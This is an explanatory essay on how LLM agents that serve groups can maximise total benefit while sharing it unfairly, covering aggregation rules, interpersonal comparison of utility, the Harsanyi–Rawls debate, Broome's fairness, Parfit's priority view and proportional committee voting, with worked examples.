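# Why LLM agents can raise a group's total benefit and still share it unfairly as the group grows

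## Stakeholders, utilities and ways of combining them

A large language model (LLM) is a program that generates text from patterns it has learned in large collections of writing. An LLM agent is a system that uses such a model to act towards a goal, often one that somebody has set in ordinary language. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) lists memory, a computer interface and web browsers among an agent's tools. The glossary of *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) adds that an agent makes plans, may delegate tasks to other agents and works "with little to no human oversight".

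Many of the jobs people give agents affect more than one person, such as planning a family holiday, drawing up a shift rota, or setting a price that suits both buyer and seller. The stakeholders are the people whose interests the outcome affects and whose preferences the agent should serve. A decision can produce a large total benefit for the group and still leave one member with very little. For this reason, *GroupTravelBench* (Cheng, Hu and colleagues, 2026), which had LLM agents plan trips for simulated groups of two to six people, scored the plans separately for average benefit and for fairness. Even the strongest agents fell short on both. A low fairness score may be due to the agents, the task, or the fairness measure itself, and telling these apart requires fairly exact definitions of benefit and fairness.

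Researchers have studied the problem in three settings. In the first, one agent serves several people at once, as in the travel benchmark. Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-User Large Language Model Agents*, treat each person as a separate principal, meaning someone on whose behalf the agent acts. Each principal has their own private information, level of authority and preferences. They point out that the chat interfaces they tested don't support separate principals, so the model receives everyone's messages combined under a single "user" role, with labels showing who wrote what.

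In other experiments, one agent divides things among recipients. In *Social Welfare Function Leaderboard* (Shi, Ma and colleagues, 2025), a model assigns tasks one at a time to 12 smaller language models of unequal ability. The tasks represent opportunities to work. An allocator that keeps choosing the most capable recipients gets more tasks solved for the money but leaves the others idle.

In other settings, several agents each act for someone. *From Chats to Markets* (2026) presents a test environment for agents that negotiate in commerce. In *Fair Agents*, Forster, Müllner and colleagues (2026) propose, but have not yet built, a tourism service in which separate agents represent travellers, businesses and third parties, and a voting rule merges the agents' ranked lists into one. They prefer a voting rule to open discussion partly because earlier work found that discussions among LLM agents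 tend to favour whichever agent speaks first or argues most fluently, regardless of the merits of the stakeholder it represents.

### Utility, and what there is to share

Utility is a number for how well an outcome satisfies one stakeholder's preferences. Theorists often use the word more broadly. In *Utilitarianism and the Theory of Justice*, Blackorby, Bossert and Donaldson (1999) treat utility as an index of how well a person's whole life goes, including health, liberty and good relationships. Experiments with agents use much narrower measures. In the travel benchmark, a traveller gains two points when an itinerary satisfies a strong preference and one when it satisfies a weak preference, and loses the same number when it violates one. Du (2026), in *Who Chooses How Preferences Are Aggregated?*, uses ratings, from 0 to 10 for invented users and from half a star to five stars for real film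 viewers. Shi and colleagues count the tasks that each recipient gets, which measures benefit only if we assume that receiving tasks is beneficial.

Aggregate utility is the sum or average of all stakeholders' utilities. For a fixed group choosing among several options, both measures give the same ranking. They can rank groups of different sizes differently, because each added person with positive utility raises the sum. Cheng and colleagues report an average, which avoids that problem but can still hide large differences between people. Two people with 6 points each have an average of 6. Six people with 10, 10, 9, 9, 2 and 2 points have an average of 7, but two of them are much worse off than anyone in the pair.

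It also matters whether the group shares one outcome, such as an itinerary or a restaurant, or divides goods, with each item or task going to one person. *Fair Public Decision Making* (Conitzer, Freeman and Shah, 2016) illustrates the difference with a couple, Alice and Bob, who are choosing where to have dinner. Alice likes Italian food and Bob likes Indian. If they were dividing a box of goods, one could ask whether Bob would rather have Alice's share, and much of the theory of fair division starts from that question. The question makes little sense for dinner, because Alice and Bob both get the same restaurant.

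A single dinner may leave no room for compromise, but over a whole evening Bob can accept Italian food in return for picking the film. A trip of several days offers many such trades, so a lopsided decision on one evening is weak evidence that the whole plan is unfair. Formally, dividing goods is a special case of shared decisions. Giving a bicycle to one of three people means choosing among three options, each of which is worth something to one person and nothing to the other two. Experiments still need to treat the two separately, because a bicycle benefits at most one person, whereas a restaurant can please everybody or nobody. The travel benchmark falls slightly between them, since the agent may split the party for part of the trip, which lowers the group's total by one point for each extra subgroup.

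### Three rules for reaching one decision

Social choice theory is the study of how to turn several people's preferences into one decision, and a procedure for doing so is called an aggregation rule. Three aggregation rules come up often in work on LLM agents. In the definitions below, *u*₁(*x*), *u*₂(*x*), …, *u*ₙ(*x*) are the utilities that option *x* gives to *n* people.

The utilitarian rule selects the option with the largest sum, *u*₁(*x*) + *u*₂(*x*) + … + *u*ₙ(*x*). Researchers who study how to recommend films or restaurants to groups call it Additive Utilitarian.

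The maximin rule selects the option *x* with the highest minimum utility, min{*u*₁(*x*), …, *u*ₙ(*x*)}. Group recommendation researchers call it Least Misery. A refinement, leximin, breaks ties by comparing the utility of the second-worst-off person under each option, then the third, and so on.

The Nash rule, which comes from John Nash's work on bargaining, selects the option *x* with the largest product of utilities, *u*₁(*x*) × *u*₂(*x*) × … × *u*ₙ(*x*). Some papers, including *Optimized Distortion and Proportional Fairness in Voting* (2022), take the *n*th root of the product, which gives the geometric mean and ranks the options in the same order. Both versions are called Nash welfare, and both are zero if anyone has zero utility.

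Suppose that Ana, Ben and Carla are going away together and have scored three destinations from 0 to 10.

| | Mountains | Coast | City |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 10 | 8 | 4 |
| Ben | 9 | 6 | 4 |
| Carla | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| Sum | **20** | 17 | 12 |
| Lowest utility | 1 | 3 | **4** |
| Product | 90 | **144** | 64 |

Under the utilitarian rule they go to the mountains, under the maximin rule to the city and under the Nash rule to the coast. If they move from the mountains to the coast, Ana loses two points, Ben loses three and Carla gains two, so the sum falls by three. The product depends on proportional changes. Ana keeps four fifths of her utility and Ben two thirds, but Carla's triples, and ⅘ × ⅔ × 3 is 1.6, so the product rises by more than half. If they then move to the city, Carla gains one more point, but Ana's utility halves and Ben's falls by another third, so the product falls. Those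 losses don't affect the maximin rule's choice, because Ana and Ben still have no less than Carla.

*Funding Public Projects* (2020) reports that the Nash product is often seen as a compromise between the utilitarian and the egalitarian approach, and it behaves like one in this table. In general, though, "compromise" is a little loose, because the product has problems that neither of the other rules shares. If every available option leaves somebody at zero, all the products are zero and the rule cannot rank the options, however much they differ for everyone else. Negative numbers are worse, because two of them multiply to a positive. A traveller in the benchmark of Cheng and colleagues can end up below zero, so applying the Nash rule to those scores would require moving the zero point first.

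Ana's, Ben's and Carla's scores don't determine which rule they ought to use, and there are moral arguments for each. All three calculations also rest on the assumption that a point means the same whoever awards it.

### Whether one person's points compare with another's

Suppose that Carla had scored the destinations out of 30 while her friends scored out of 10. Her preferences are the same and only the numbers change, from 1, 3 and 4 to 3, 9 and 12. Or suppose that Carla never gives anything less than a 6, so that her scores read 7, 9 and 10. This is what happens to the three decisions:

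| | Original scores | Carla's scores times three | Carla's scores plus six |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian rule | Mountains | Coast | Mountains |
| Maximin rule | City | Coast | Mountains |
| Nash rule | Coast | Coast | Mountains |

Stretching Carla's scale changes the utilitarian and maximin decisions, while shifting it changes the maximin and Nash decisions. Each rule depends on a different kind of comparison between people, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* sets these out. A sum requires common units, so that we can say whether Carla's gain from a change of plan is larger or smaller than Ana's loss. Where each person's scale begins does not matter, since adding a constant to all of Carla's scores raises every total equally. In symbols, we may replace each *u*ᵢ by *a* · *u*ᵢ + *b*ᵢ, where the constant *b*ᵢ can differ from person to person but the multiplier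 *a* must be the same for all. The maximin rule requires comparable levels, so that we can say who is worst off, but it does not require common units.

The Nash rule needs neither. If Carla's scale triples, the product for every destination also triples, so the ranking doesn't change. The rule does require a meaningful zero for each person. *Invariant Price of Anarchy and Multiplicative Smoothness* (Shilov, Nax and Bolognani, 2026) obtains one by measuring each person's utility as a surplus over a fixed fallback in which nobody receives anything, and it assumes that everyone prefers every other outcome to that fallback. It then shows that results for the product do not depend on the units each person uses, whereas the corresponding results for a sum do. For the three friends, the natural fallback might be staying at home. If Carla would rather stay at home than go to the mountains, the assumption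 fails for that destination.

Whoever picks the scale can tilt the result. *Justifications of Welfare Guarantees under Normalized Utilities* (2019) observes that a sum favours people whose utilities are large numbers, while a rule that prioritises the worst-off favours people whose utilities are small numbers. Carla's case shows both effects. Tripling her scores moves the utilitarian choice from her least favourite destination to her second choice, and moves the maximin choice away from her favourite.

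A common fix is to normalise, for instance by giving everybody the same number of points to spread over the options, much as every voter has one vote. This makes the arithmetic well defined, but it doesn't necessarily make the comparison fair. Normalising treats people as equally well off when each gets their favourite thing. The standard objection, given in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, is that someone content with cheap food would then count as being as well served as someone whom only caviar satisfies. Comparing resources instead of satisfaction avoids this problem. Shi and colleagues in effect do this when they count tasks, but the count doesn't measure how much anyone wanted the work.

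Experimenters mostly decide by assumption how one person's utility compares with another's. Du tells the models that the 0–10 scale has the same interpretation for both invented users, which makes it legitimate to add their scores. Du keeps the film viewers' original star ratings, so three stars from a harsh critic count as much as three from an easy-going viewer. Cheng and colleagues fix the points for strong and weak preferences in advance, so one traveller's "must" weighs the same as another's. These conventions are reasonable for a test, but a finding that an agent "raised total utility" holds relative to them.

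### Two meanings of "group fairness"

Distributive fairness, the kind that matters for Ana, Ben and Carla, concerns how acceptably benefits are spread over the individual members of a group. In machine learning, however, "group fairness" usually means parity between demographic groups. For example, a bank's lending software has statistical parity if it approves the same share of applications from women as from men. Forster and colleagues use "fairness" partly in this demographic sense when they discuss the proportional representation of protected groups in recommendations.

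Parity of that kind can exist without any fairness inside the group. An agent could plan a thousand trips for mixed parties of four and completely neglect one traveller on every trip. If that traveller is a woman half the time and a man the other half, an audit by sex would find nothing wrong.

The travel benchmark's Group Fairness measure compares individuals within a travel party. Cheng and colleagues divide the lowest utility in the party by the highest and multiply by 100. For the three friends, the mountains would score 10, the coast 37.5 and the city 100, even though nobody gets more than 4 points out of 10 in the city.

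### What it means for an agent to maximise a total

Claims that LLM agents "optimise" or "maximise" a group's total benefit can mean different things. An agent may have been explicitly told to find the option with the largest sum. Du tested this with three models, GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5 and Qwen 3.6 Plus, on 250 sets of ratings for which the utilitarian and maximin rules select different options. All three models applied both rules without error when told which one to use. The cases were small, with two users, five options and all ratings visible, but they show that a model that passes over the maximin option in a problem of that size may still be able to find it.

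Maximising can also refer to training. Developers commonly tune models by reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people judge a model's answers and training pushes the model towards the answers they liked. Yang and colleagues note that this typically reduces many people's preferences to one number, the reward, and Forster and colleagues note that it tends to treat disagreement among the judges as noise. Training on this pooled reward does not make a model follow the utilitarian rule of adding up the utilities of whichever group it is serving. The judges were rating answers, mostly in conversations with a single user, and Ana, Ben and Carla were not among them. Such training may well leave a model poorly prepared for conflicts between users, as Yang and colleagues argue.

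Most experiments on agents and groups show only that an agent's choices resemble those of a maximiser, which is weaker than either of these. An agent that sends the three friends to the mountains has made the utilitarian choice, but it would have made the same choice by counting first preferences, since Ana and Ben both like the mountains best, or by overlooking Carla's message. Du guards against part of this problem by concentrating on cases where the utilitarian and maximin rules disagree, and even then uses the labels only to mean that a choice matches a rule's output, not that the model followed the rule. Shi and colleagues write more freely of a "utilitarian" orientation in most of the models they tested. Their evidence is that tasks are concentrated on the more productive recipients, but a habit of returning to whoever succeeded last time could produce much the same pattern.

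## Whether a larger total can justify an unequal share

Under the utilitarian rule, Ana, Ben and Carla go to the mountains, where Carla gets 1 point out of 10. She could reasonably ask why her friends' enjoyment should make up for a holiday that is almost worthless to her. Philosophers and economists have argued about this for decades, mostly in relation to hospitals, taxes and whole societies. Some of their arguments apply better than others to a group of three.

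### Harsanyi's case for the sum

Suppose somebody had to pick the destination knowing they had an equal chance of being Ana, Ben or Carla. The economist Harsanyi (1975), in *Can the Maximin Principle Serve as a Basis for Morality*, holds that moral judgements take this form. With *n* people, the chooser has a probability of 1/*n* of taking each person's place, from the best-off to the worst-off. On this view, a rational chooser maximises expected utility, which means picking the option with the highest average utility because each place is equally likely. The mountains average about 6.7, the coast about 5.7 and the city 4, so the chooser picks the mountains and accepts a one-in-three risk of being Carla there.

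In 1955 Harsanyi had also proved a theorem that leads to a sum without this thought experiment. The first premise is that each person's preferences among risky prospects obey the axioms of expected utility theory. The second is that society's preferences, or those of an observer judging on its behalf, obey the same axioms. The third, a weak form of the Pareto principle, is that society is indifferent between two prospects if every individual is. The guide *Harsanyi Utilitarian Theorems without Tears* notes that Harsanyi used this "indifference" version in 1955. It follows from the three premises that society's utility must be a weighted sum of individual utilities, *a*₁*u*₁ + *a*₂*u*₂ + … + *a*ₙ*u*ₙ, plus a constant.

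For example, suppose two people can have utilities of (10, 0), (0, 10) or (5, 5), and society regards the first two as equally good. If a fair coin toss decides between (10, 0) and (0, 10), each person has an expected utility of 5 and is indifferent between the toss and a certain 5. By the Pareto premise, society is then indifferent between the toss and (5, 5). Society's preferences also follow expected utility theory, so the toss is worth the average of (10, 0) and (0, 10). Since those two are equally good, the toss is exactly as good as either of them. So (10, 0) is exactly as good as (5, 5), and the premises together rule out any preference for equality, even though none of them is about equality.

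The theorem does not determine how much weight each person's utility gets. As the forum post *Harsanyi's simple “proof” of utilitarianism* observes, everyone's utility counts, but some people's may count for more than others'. With the indifference version of the Pareto premise, a weight could even be zero or negative. Harsanyi justified equal weights by imagining an equal chance of being anyone, so his case for them still depends on that thought experiment.

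There is also a dispute about what the theorem adds up. Fleurbaey and Mongin (2018) quote the economist Amartya Sen's complaint that the theorem has no independent concept of individual utility, and so is a much weaker claim than classical utilitarianism. The *u*'s represent people's choices under risk, but they may not measure how well people's lives go. Fleurbaey and Mongin defend Harsanyi by arguing that an observer who already adds up welfare in the classical sense could naturally accept the theorem's conditions for lotteries. This defense helps only those who believe that such a quantity exists. Ratings out of 10, like those Du gave to language models, are not utilities in the theorem's sense unless they also describe how people would gamble, so the theorem gives no direct support for summing them.

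### Rawls, and Harsanyi's attack on maximin

A person can reasonably accept a painful year in exchange for ten good ones, because the same person lives through both. In *A Theory of Justice*, first published in 1971, the philosopher Rawls (1999) objects that utilitarians extend this reasoning to a whole society as if it were one person, and so ignore the separateness of persons. Ana's enjoyment of her week in the mountains does not compensate Carla, because Carla doesn't experience that enjoyment.

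Rawls asks what principles people would agree on for their society's institutions if they did not know their own social position, interests or talents. This resembles Harsanyi's thought experiment, but Rawls does not let people assign probabilities without evidence, so they judge each arrangement by the worst position it might give them. This is the maximin rule, and it leads to the difference principle, which accepts inequalities only if they benefit the least advantaged. High pay for surgeons would be acceptable if it left the poorest better off than equal pay would. Rawls also holds that no economic gain can justify giving up basic liberties.

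Harsanyi had used a similar device before Rawls did, and objects only to using maximin to choose. In his example, someone in New York has two offers, a tedious and badly paid job at home and an excellent one in Chicago that requires a flight. The worst outcome of the Chicago offer is death in a plane crash, so maximin requires taking the New York job, however small the risk and however good the alternative. Harsanyi argues that a person who follows maximin in effect behaves as if the worst possibility were certain or nearly so.

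In one of Harsanyi's moral counterexamples to the difference principle, two patients have pneumonia and there is only enough antibiotic for one. The first is otherwise healthy, while the second has terminal cancer and would gain a few months. On his reading, the principle requires giving the drug to the cancer patient. It would also require society to pay for a treatment that very slightly helped one severely disabled person, even if the cost deprived many others of higher education.

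The medical example is a stronger objection than the flight to Chicago. On the flight, the same person takes the risk and gets the benefit, and Rawls allows that kind of trade-off within a single life. The patients are separate people, yet many readers will still want to give the drug to the one it would save.

Rawls accepts that the principle gives the worst-off this priority and defends it with Kant's principle that people should treat one another as ends and never merely as means. Harsanyi finds this forced, arguing that declining to give someone a drug they had no prior right to does not use them, and that if it did, withholding the drug from the patient with more to gain would be at least as bad. In a 1974 paper Rawls gave a different defence, that "maximin is a macro not a micro principle", meant for a society's institutions and not for a doctor's treatment of patients. Harsanyi replies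 that the examples scale up easily, since a health service also has to decide whether to favour the patients who would benefit most or the most ill.

The case for having an agent protect Carla, the worst-off member of the travel party, needs support other than Rawls's theory of just institutions. If Rawls is right about scale, the difference principle doesn't apply to a holiday, and if Harsanyi is right, it applies but so do the counterexamples.

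### Fair chances and fair claims

In 1967 the economist Peter Diamond objected to the second premise of Harsanyi's theorem, that society's preferences obey expected utility theory. Piller's *Treating Broome Fairly* explains the objection with a case in which two people would benefit equally from something that can't be divided, and giving it to either is equally good. Expected utility theory implies that tossing a coin to decide who gets it is exactly as good as giving it to either person, so there is no reason to toss. Diamond thought the toss was better because it gives both people a fair chance. On his view, the toss in the earlier calculation need not be exactly as good as (10, 0), so society can prefer the toss, and with it (5, 5), to giving everything to one person.

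A utilitarian can answer that losing a fair toss and simply being passed over are different outcomes, which may have different values. The utilitarian can then keep the axiom, but must accept that how a group treats its members matters as well as what they receive.

The philosopher John Broome offers an explanation of why the toss is better. He uses the word "claim" for a duty, owed to a particular person, to give them something. Children have a claim to their parents' attention, and people who worked equally hard on a project may have equal claims to the proceeds. Fairness requires that people's claims "should be satisfied in proportion to their strength". It concerns only how people are treated relative to one another, so if two people have equal claims and neither gets anything, the result is perfectly fair. A lottery is second best because it gives people with equal claims the same chance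 but leaves them with unequal shares.

Piller describes children who want different outings on a Sunday. They may prefer staying at home to a draw that a sibling might win, and Broome's theory supports this preference on grounds of fairness. Their parents may still decide that one happy child is better than none, since fairness is only one consideration and a large enough benefit can outweigh it. Broome (1998), in *Kamm on fairness*, argues similarly about choosing between saving five people and saving one. He holds that tossing a coin is the only fair procedure, but that one should save the five without tossing it because the greater good overrides fairness.

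It is harder to say what is fair when claims are unequal. The philosopher Brad Hooker imagines one person who needs a medicine to save their life and another who needs it to save a little finger. If a life matters a thousand times as much as a finger, a proportional lottery would give the second person roughly one chance in a thousand, and Hooker sees nothing unfair in giving them none. Piller answers that Broome's theory doesn't recommend a lottery here, because it would be much more unfair for the person with the weaker claim to win than to be passed over. The reply is plausible, but it means that proportional chances are not always the fairest procedure, and someone has to judge when claims are close enough for a lottery.

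### Equality or priority

Carla's friends might want to help her because she has less than they do, or because 1 point out of 10 is very little. These reasons often support the same action, but Parfit's *Equality or Priority* shows that they are different. Parfit starts from Thomas Nagel's example of a parent choosing between the city and the suburbs for two children, one healthy and one with a painful handicap. The child with the handicap could get special treatment in the city, and the healthy child would flourish in the suburbs. Parfit gives the healthy child 20 in the city and 25 in the suburbs, and the other child 10 in the city and 9 in the suburbs. The suburbs have the larger total, 34 against 30, so a parent who chooses the city puts a gain of 1 for the worse-off child above a gain of 5 for the other.

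One reason to object to an unequal share is that it is bad in itself for some people to be worse off than others. Parfit calls people who believe this Telic Egalitarians, and nearly all of them care about total benefit too. The levelling-down objection to their view is that if inequality is bad in itself, removing it must be an improvement in one respect, however it happens. A disaster that made everyone as badly off as the worst-off person would then be good in one way, and so would blinding the sighted, even if neither helped anyone.

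Egalitarians can say that levelling down is still worse all things considered. Parfit answers in a later article that this misses the point, because it is implausible that such a change is better in any way. The objection is stronger against a score that measures only equality. In the travel benchmark of Cheng and colleagues, for example, spoiling the happiest traveller's holiday could raise the fairness score.

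The alternative is the Priority View, which holds that benefits matter more the worse off the recipients are. Parfit compares this to people high on a mountain, who find it harder to breathe because of the altitude and would still find it harder if nobody stood lower down. Similarly, a benefit to Carla matters more because she is at 1, and it would matter just as much if Ana and Ben were also at 1. On this view, making Ana and Ben worse off gains nothing, so the levelling-down objection doesn't apply.

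The Priority View also differs from maximin because it allows enough benefits for better-off people to outweigh a benefit to the worst-off. Parfit leaves it to judgement how much is enough, so two people can both accept the view and still disagree about the mountains.

### How numbers count

The philosopher Thomas Scanlon's best-known example, from *What We Owe to Each Other*, sets one person's pain against many small pleasures. *Philosophers and the World Cup* (Bertram, 2006) reproduces the passage. Equipment has fallen on Jones in the transmitter room of a television station. His hand is crushed and he is receiving extremely painful shocks. Rescuing him means interrupting a World Cup match for fifteen minutes, and the match will last another hour. Waiting will not make the injury worse, but he will be in pain the whole time.

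If Jones's hour of pain is 10,000 times as bad as one viewer's interruption, then judging by the total, we should leave him there once there are 10,001 viewers. Worse pain would only raise the number of viewers required. Scanlon thinks we should rescue Jones at once, however many people are watching. On his theory, an act is wrong if it violates principles that nobody could reasonably reject, and only individuals' objections count. No single viewer has an objection nearly as strong as Jones's, and the viewers cannot combine theirs into a larger one.

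In a blog post, Bertram doubts that most people share the intuition. One post is weak evidence of what most people think, but the doubt is fair because the example depends on readers already having that intuition. A second difficulty is that comparing objections one person at a time seems to give too little weight to the number of people affected. When we can save either five lives or one, each person has an equally strong objection to not being saved, yet few people would treat the two options as equal.

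Many philosophers therefore look for a position in between, on which losses add up only if they are serious enough compared with what is at stake on the other side. *How to count sore throats* defends such a view about a choice between saving one person's life and saving another's while also curing a third person's sore throat. It argues that we should toss a coin, because letting the sore throat decide would take away someone's 50% chance of living, which no number of sore throats can outweigh.

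Suppose one plan gives everyone in a small group 9 points except one person, who gets 1, while an even plan gives everyone 6. If all newcomers share the majority's taste, each one adds 9 points to the first plan's total and 6 to the even plan's.

| People | Total, lopsided plan | Total, even plan | Weight on the left-out person's points at which the plans tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10 | **12** | 0.6 |
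| 3 | **19** | 18 | 1.2 |
| 4 | **28** | 24 | 1.8 |
| 5 | **37** | 30 | 2.4 |
| 6 | **46** | 36 | 3.0 |

Under the lopsided plan, the left-out person gets 5 points less than under the even plan and everyone else gets 3 more, whatever the size of the group. A pair that follows the sum chooses the even plan, and any larger group chooses the lopsided one. Each newcomer adds 3 points to the majority's gain, so the left-out person's points would need more and more weight for the even plan to be chosen. The Nash rule chooses the even plan in groups of up to five but switches at six, where the product is 59,049 for the lopsided plan and 46,656 for the even one. Only maximin chooses the even plan at every group size. This pattern depends on the newcomers' preferences. If some of them agreed with the left-out person, the even plan would still be chosen in somewhat larger groups, or the majority might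 change.

### What utilitarians can answer

Utilitarians have a good reason to care about people who have little, because a hundred dollars usually does more for a poor person than for a rich one. Economists call this diminishing marginal utility, and it means that total utility is often highest when money is divided roughly equally. But this argument is about resources, while Parfit's figures, like those in the table, measure benefits. Each extra unit is an equal benefit whoever gets it, so the figures already account for diminishing marginal utility. The argument also doesn't always favour the worse-off, since the otherwise healthy pneumonia patient gets more from the drug than the dying one.

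An unequal share may still matter to a utilitarian when scores only approximate utility. In the travel benchmark, the fifth strong preference that an itinerary satisfies earns a traveller as many points as the first. If the first makes a bigger difference to a person's holiday, those points undervalue what a neglected traveller would gain. A utilitarian could then object to a lopsided plan because the points mismeasure the total benefit.

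The levelling-down objection also helps the utilitarian, but only against people who value equality for its own sake, not against those who hold the Priority View. Maximin ranks reducing everyone to the level of the worst-off as neither better nor worse, because the lowest utility stays the same, while leximin ranks it as worse.

Harsanyi's deeper reply is that the sum shows equal concern for everyone. Carla's points count as much as Ana's, and she loses only because the others have more points at stake. He adds that under maximin, everyone except the worst-off person could legitimately complain that one person gets undue priority. But maximin and the priority view also show equal concern in this sense, since their rankings would stay the same if Carla and Ana swapped scores. They differ from utilitarianism in how much a point counts at different levels of well-being, and to defend his position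 on that, Harsanyi has to rely on expected utility theory and on the equal chance of being anyone. Carla never had that chance: she knows which of the three she is, and if the group's tastes don't change, she may lose every time.

### Five delighted and one let down

The last row of the table could describe six people choosing between two holiday plans. One plan gives five of them 9 points each and the sixth person 1, and the other gives everyone 6.

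By Harsanyi's principle, the lopsided plan is better because its average is about 7.7, against 6 for the even plan. By maximin, the even plan is better, and would be even if it gave everyone only 2. Someone who values equality in itself will think the even plan better in one respect and the lopsided plan better in another, and must weigh the two. On the Priority View, the even plan is better only if a point for the sixth traveller matters more than three times as much as a point for any of the others.

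Scanlon's individual comparison favours the even plan, since the sixth traveller's loss of 5 is larger than anyone else's loss of 3. But unlike in the transmitter room case, the losses here are of similar size. A view that allows comparable losses to be added together could justify favouring the five, who would together lose 15 points.

For Broome, fairness depends on what each traveller has a claim to. If all six paid the same and nobody has a special need, their claims are presumably equal, and the even plan is completely fair. Cancelling the trip would be just as fair, since everyone would get nothing, so fairness cannot be the only consideration. The lopsided plan is unfair to the sixth traveller, and whether its extra 10 points justify the unfairness is a matter of judgement.

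Diamond's objection suggests that if there are six lopsided plans, each of which fails a different person, the group could also roll a die to choose one. Everyone would then expect about 7.7 points, and if the points reflect how they feel about risk, all six would prefer the roll to a certain 6. On a longer trip they might take turns instead, so that each person had one bad day. The die would still leave somebody with a holiday worth 1 point, and a person who judges fairness by results will not think that an equal chance beforehand makes up for it.

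## What theorems show about total benefit and fair shares as groups grow

Four people are planning a day with four activity slots. Two like only A-activities, such as museums, and two like only B-activities, such as beaches. Each activity gives one point to everyone who likes it. Exactly two people like each activity, so every plan totals 8 points and all plans are equally good under the utilitarian rule. A plan with two activities of each type gives everyone 2 points.

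Two more A-lovers then join. Each A-activity now pleases four people and each B-activity still pleases two, so a day of only A-activities totals 16 points, against 12 for a day with two of each. If the group chooses the day with the highest total, average utility rises from 2 to about 2.67, but the lowest utility falls from 2 to 0.

| Plan | Each A-lover gets | Each B-lover gets | Total, four people | Total, six people | Product, six people |
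|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 A, 0 B | 4 | 0 | 8 | **16** | 0 |
| 3 A, 1 B | 3 | 1 | 8 | 14 | **81** |
| 2 A, 2 B | 2 | 2 | 8 | 12 | 64 |
| 1 A, 3 B | 1 | 3 | 8 | 10 | 9 |
| 0 A, 4 B | 0 | 4 | 8 | 8 | 0 |

In the larger group the maximin rule still chooses two of each, while the Nash rule chooses three A-activities and one B-activity.

For the original four, all five plans gave the same total benefit, so a planner maximising the sum could choose the even plan or fill the day with museums. The newcomers broke that tie against the even plan. If one A-lover and one B-lover had joined instead, the plans would still have tied.

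Larger groups are more often unbalanced, though. Suppose a coin toss decides whether each person is an A-lover or a B-lover. Two people either agree or split evenly, so the largest total never requires leaving one of them with nothing. A group of four splits three to one half the time, and the largest total then requires leaving one person with nothing. In a group of six, the largest total requires leaving at least one person with nothing about 66% of the time. Groups of three and five cannot split evenly, so their figures are higher, at 75% and 94%.

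### What a like-minded minority can claim

Social choice theorists study this kind of problem as approval-based committee voting. Each of *n* voters approves any number of candidates, and a rule selects a committee of *k*. In the travel example, the activities are the candidates and the slots are the committee seats. *Justified Representation in Approval-Based Committee Voting* (Aziz, Brill and colleagues, 2014) mentions automated agents deciding on a set of plans as one application.

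The simplest rule, approval voting, selects the *k* candidates with the most approvals. If a voter's utility is the number of committee members they approve of, this is the utilitarian rule, meaning it maximizes total utility. Aziz and colleagues point out that if 51% of voters approve the same *k* candidates and the others approve a completely different set, none of the minority's candidates are selected. The rule counts approvals for each candidate separately, so one voter's fourth representative adds as much to the total as another voter's first.

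They propose a minimum standard called justified representation. With *n* voters and *k* seats, a group of *n*/*k* voters is large enough to deserve one seat. A committee fails the standard if at least *n*/*k* voters all approve the same candidate but none of them approves anyone on the committee. For six travellers and four slots, *n*/*k* is 1.5, so the two B-lovers are a large enough group and the all-A plan fails. A stronger version, extended justified representation, covers larger groups. If at least *ℓ* · *n*/*k* voters all approve the same *ℓ* or more candidates, at least one of those voters must approve at least *ℓ* members of the committee.

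Proportional approval voting meets both standards. The Danish polymath Thorvald Thiele proposed it in the 19th century. A voter's first approved candidate on the committee counts for 1, the second for ½, the third for ⅓ and so on, and the rule selects the committee with the highest total score. In the group of six, replacing the fourth A-activity with a B-activity lowers the score of each of the four A-lovers by ¼ and raises that of each of the two B-lovers by 1, so the total rises by 1. A second replacement would lower each A-lover's score by ⅓ and raise each B-lover's by only ½, so the total would fall by ⅓. The rule therefore selects three A-activities and one B-activity, as the Nash rule does.

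The same comparison explains why the rule always provides justified representation. If a voter has *w* approved members on the committee, removing any one of them lowers that voter's score by 1/*w*, so the losses from removing each one separately add up to 1. If some voters have no approved members, the losses across all *n* voters add up to less than *n*, so removing at least one of the *k* members lowers the total score by less than *n*/*k*. Replacing that member with a candidate approved by *n*/*k* unrepresented voters would add at least *n*/*k*, which raises the total. A committee with the highest score therefore cannot leave such a group unrepresented.

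A traveller whose tastes no one else shares has less protection, and loses it as the group grows. The next table shows how many of the four activities each rule gives a single B-lover when everyone else is an A-lover.

| People | *n*/*k* | Utilitarian | Proportional approval | Nash | Maximin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | any number | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 0.75 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 4 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
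| 5 | 1.25 | 0 | 0 or 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 6 | 1.5 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 |

With up to four people, one person is a large enough group to deserve a slot. With six, the B-lover's proportional share is two thirds of a slot, and proportional approval voting gives them none. The Nash rule still gives them one, because it maximizes the product of everyone's benefits, and a single zero would make that product zero. Even so, under the Nash rule the B-lover gets as much as the other person in a pair, but only a third as much as each of the others in a group of three or more. Equality can therefore fall as groups grow, even under a rule meant to protect minorities.

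*Individual Representation in Approval-Based Committee Voting* (2021) observes that both standards also treat a group as represented once a single member is. This makes no difference when a minority's members have identical tastes, as the B-lovers do, but people who agree on one activity may disagree about the rest. An activity that only one of them likes would then satisfy justified representation for all of them.

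The way a planner searches for a plan can also affect how fair the plan is. Finding the best committee under proportional approval voting is computationally hard for large problems, so a common shortcut fills one seat at a time with the candidate that raises the score most. Aziz and colleagues show that this shortcut can fail justified representation. It can also leave out someone who could have been represented without dropping anyone else. *A Quantitative Analysis of Multi-Winner Rules* (Lackner and Skowron, 2018) gives an example with 20 voters and two seats. The shortcut first picks the most popular candidate, who has ten supporters, and then adds one supported by seven other voters. Two candidates with nine supporters each would have represented the same 17 people and one more. An agent that fills an itinerary slot by slot could make the same mistake, even with a sensible measure of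 fairness.

### How much approval a proportional rule gives up

In an example from Lackner and Skowron, 30 voters approve three candidates, 20 approve three others, 5 approve a further three, and there are three seats. Approval voting gives all the seats to the candidates approved by the 30. At the other extreme, the Chamberlin–Courant rule maximises the number of voters who approve at least one winner, so it gives each group one seat.

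| | Seats for the 30, the 20 and the 5 | Total approvals | People with a representative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval voting | 3, 0, 0 | **90** | 30 |
| Proportional approval voting | 2, 1, 0 | 80 | 50 |
| Chamberlin–Courant | 1, 1, 1 | 55 | **55** |

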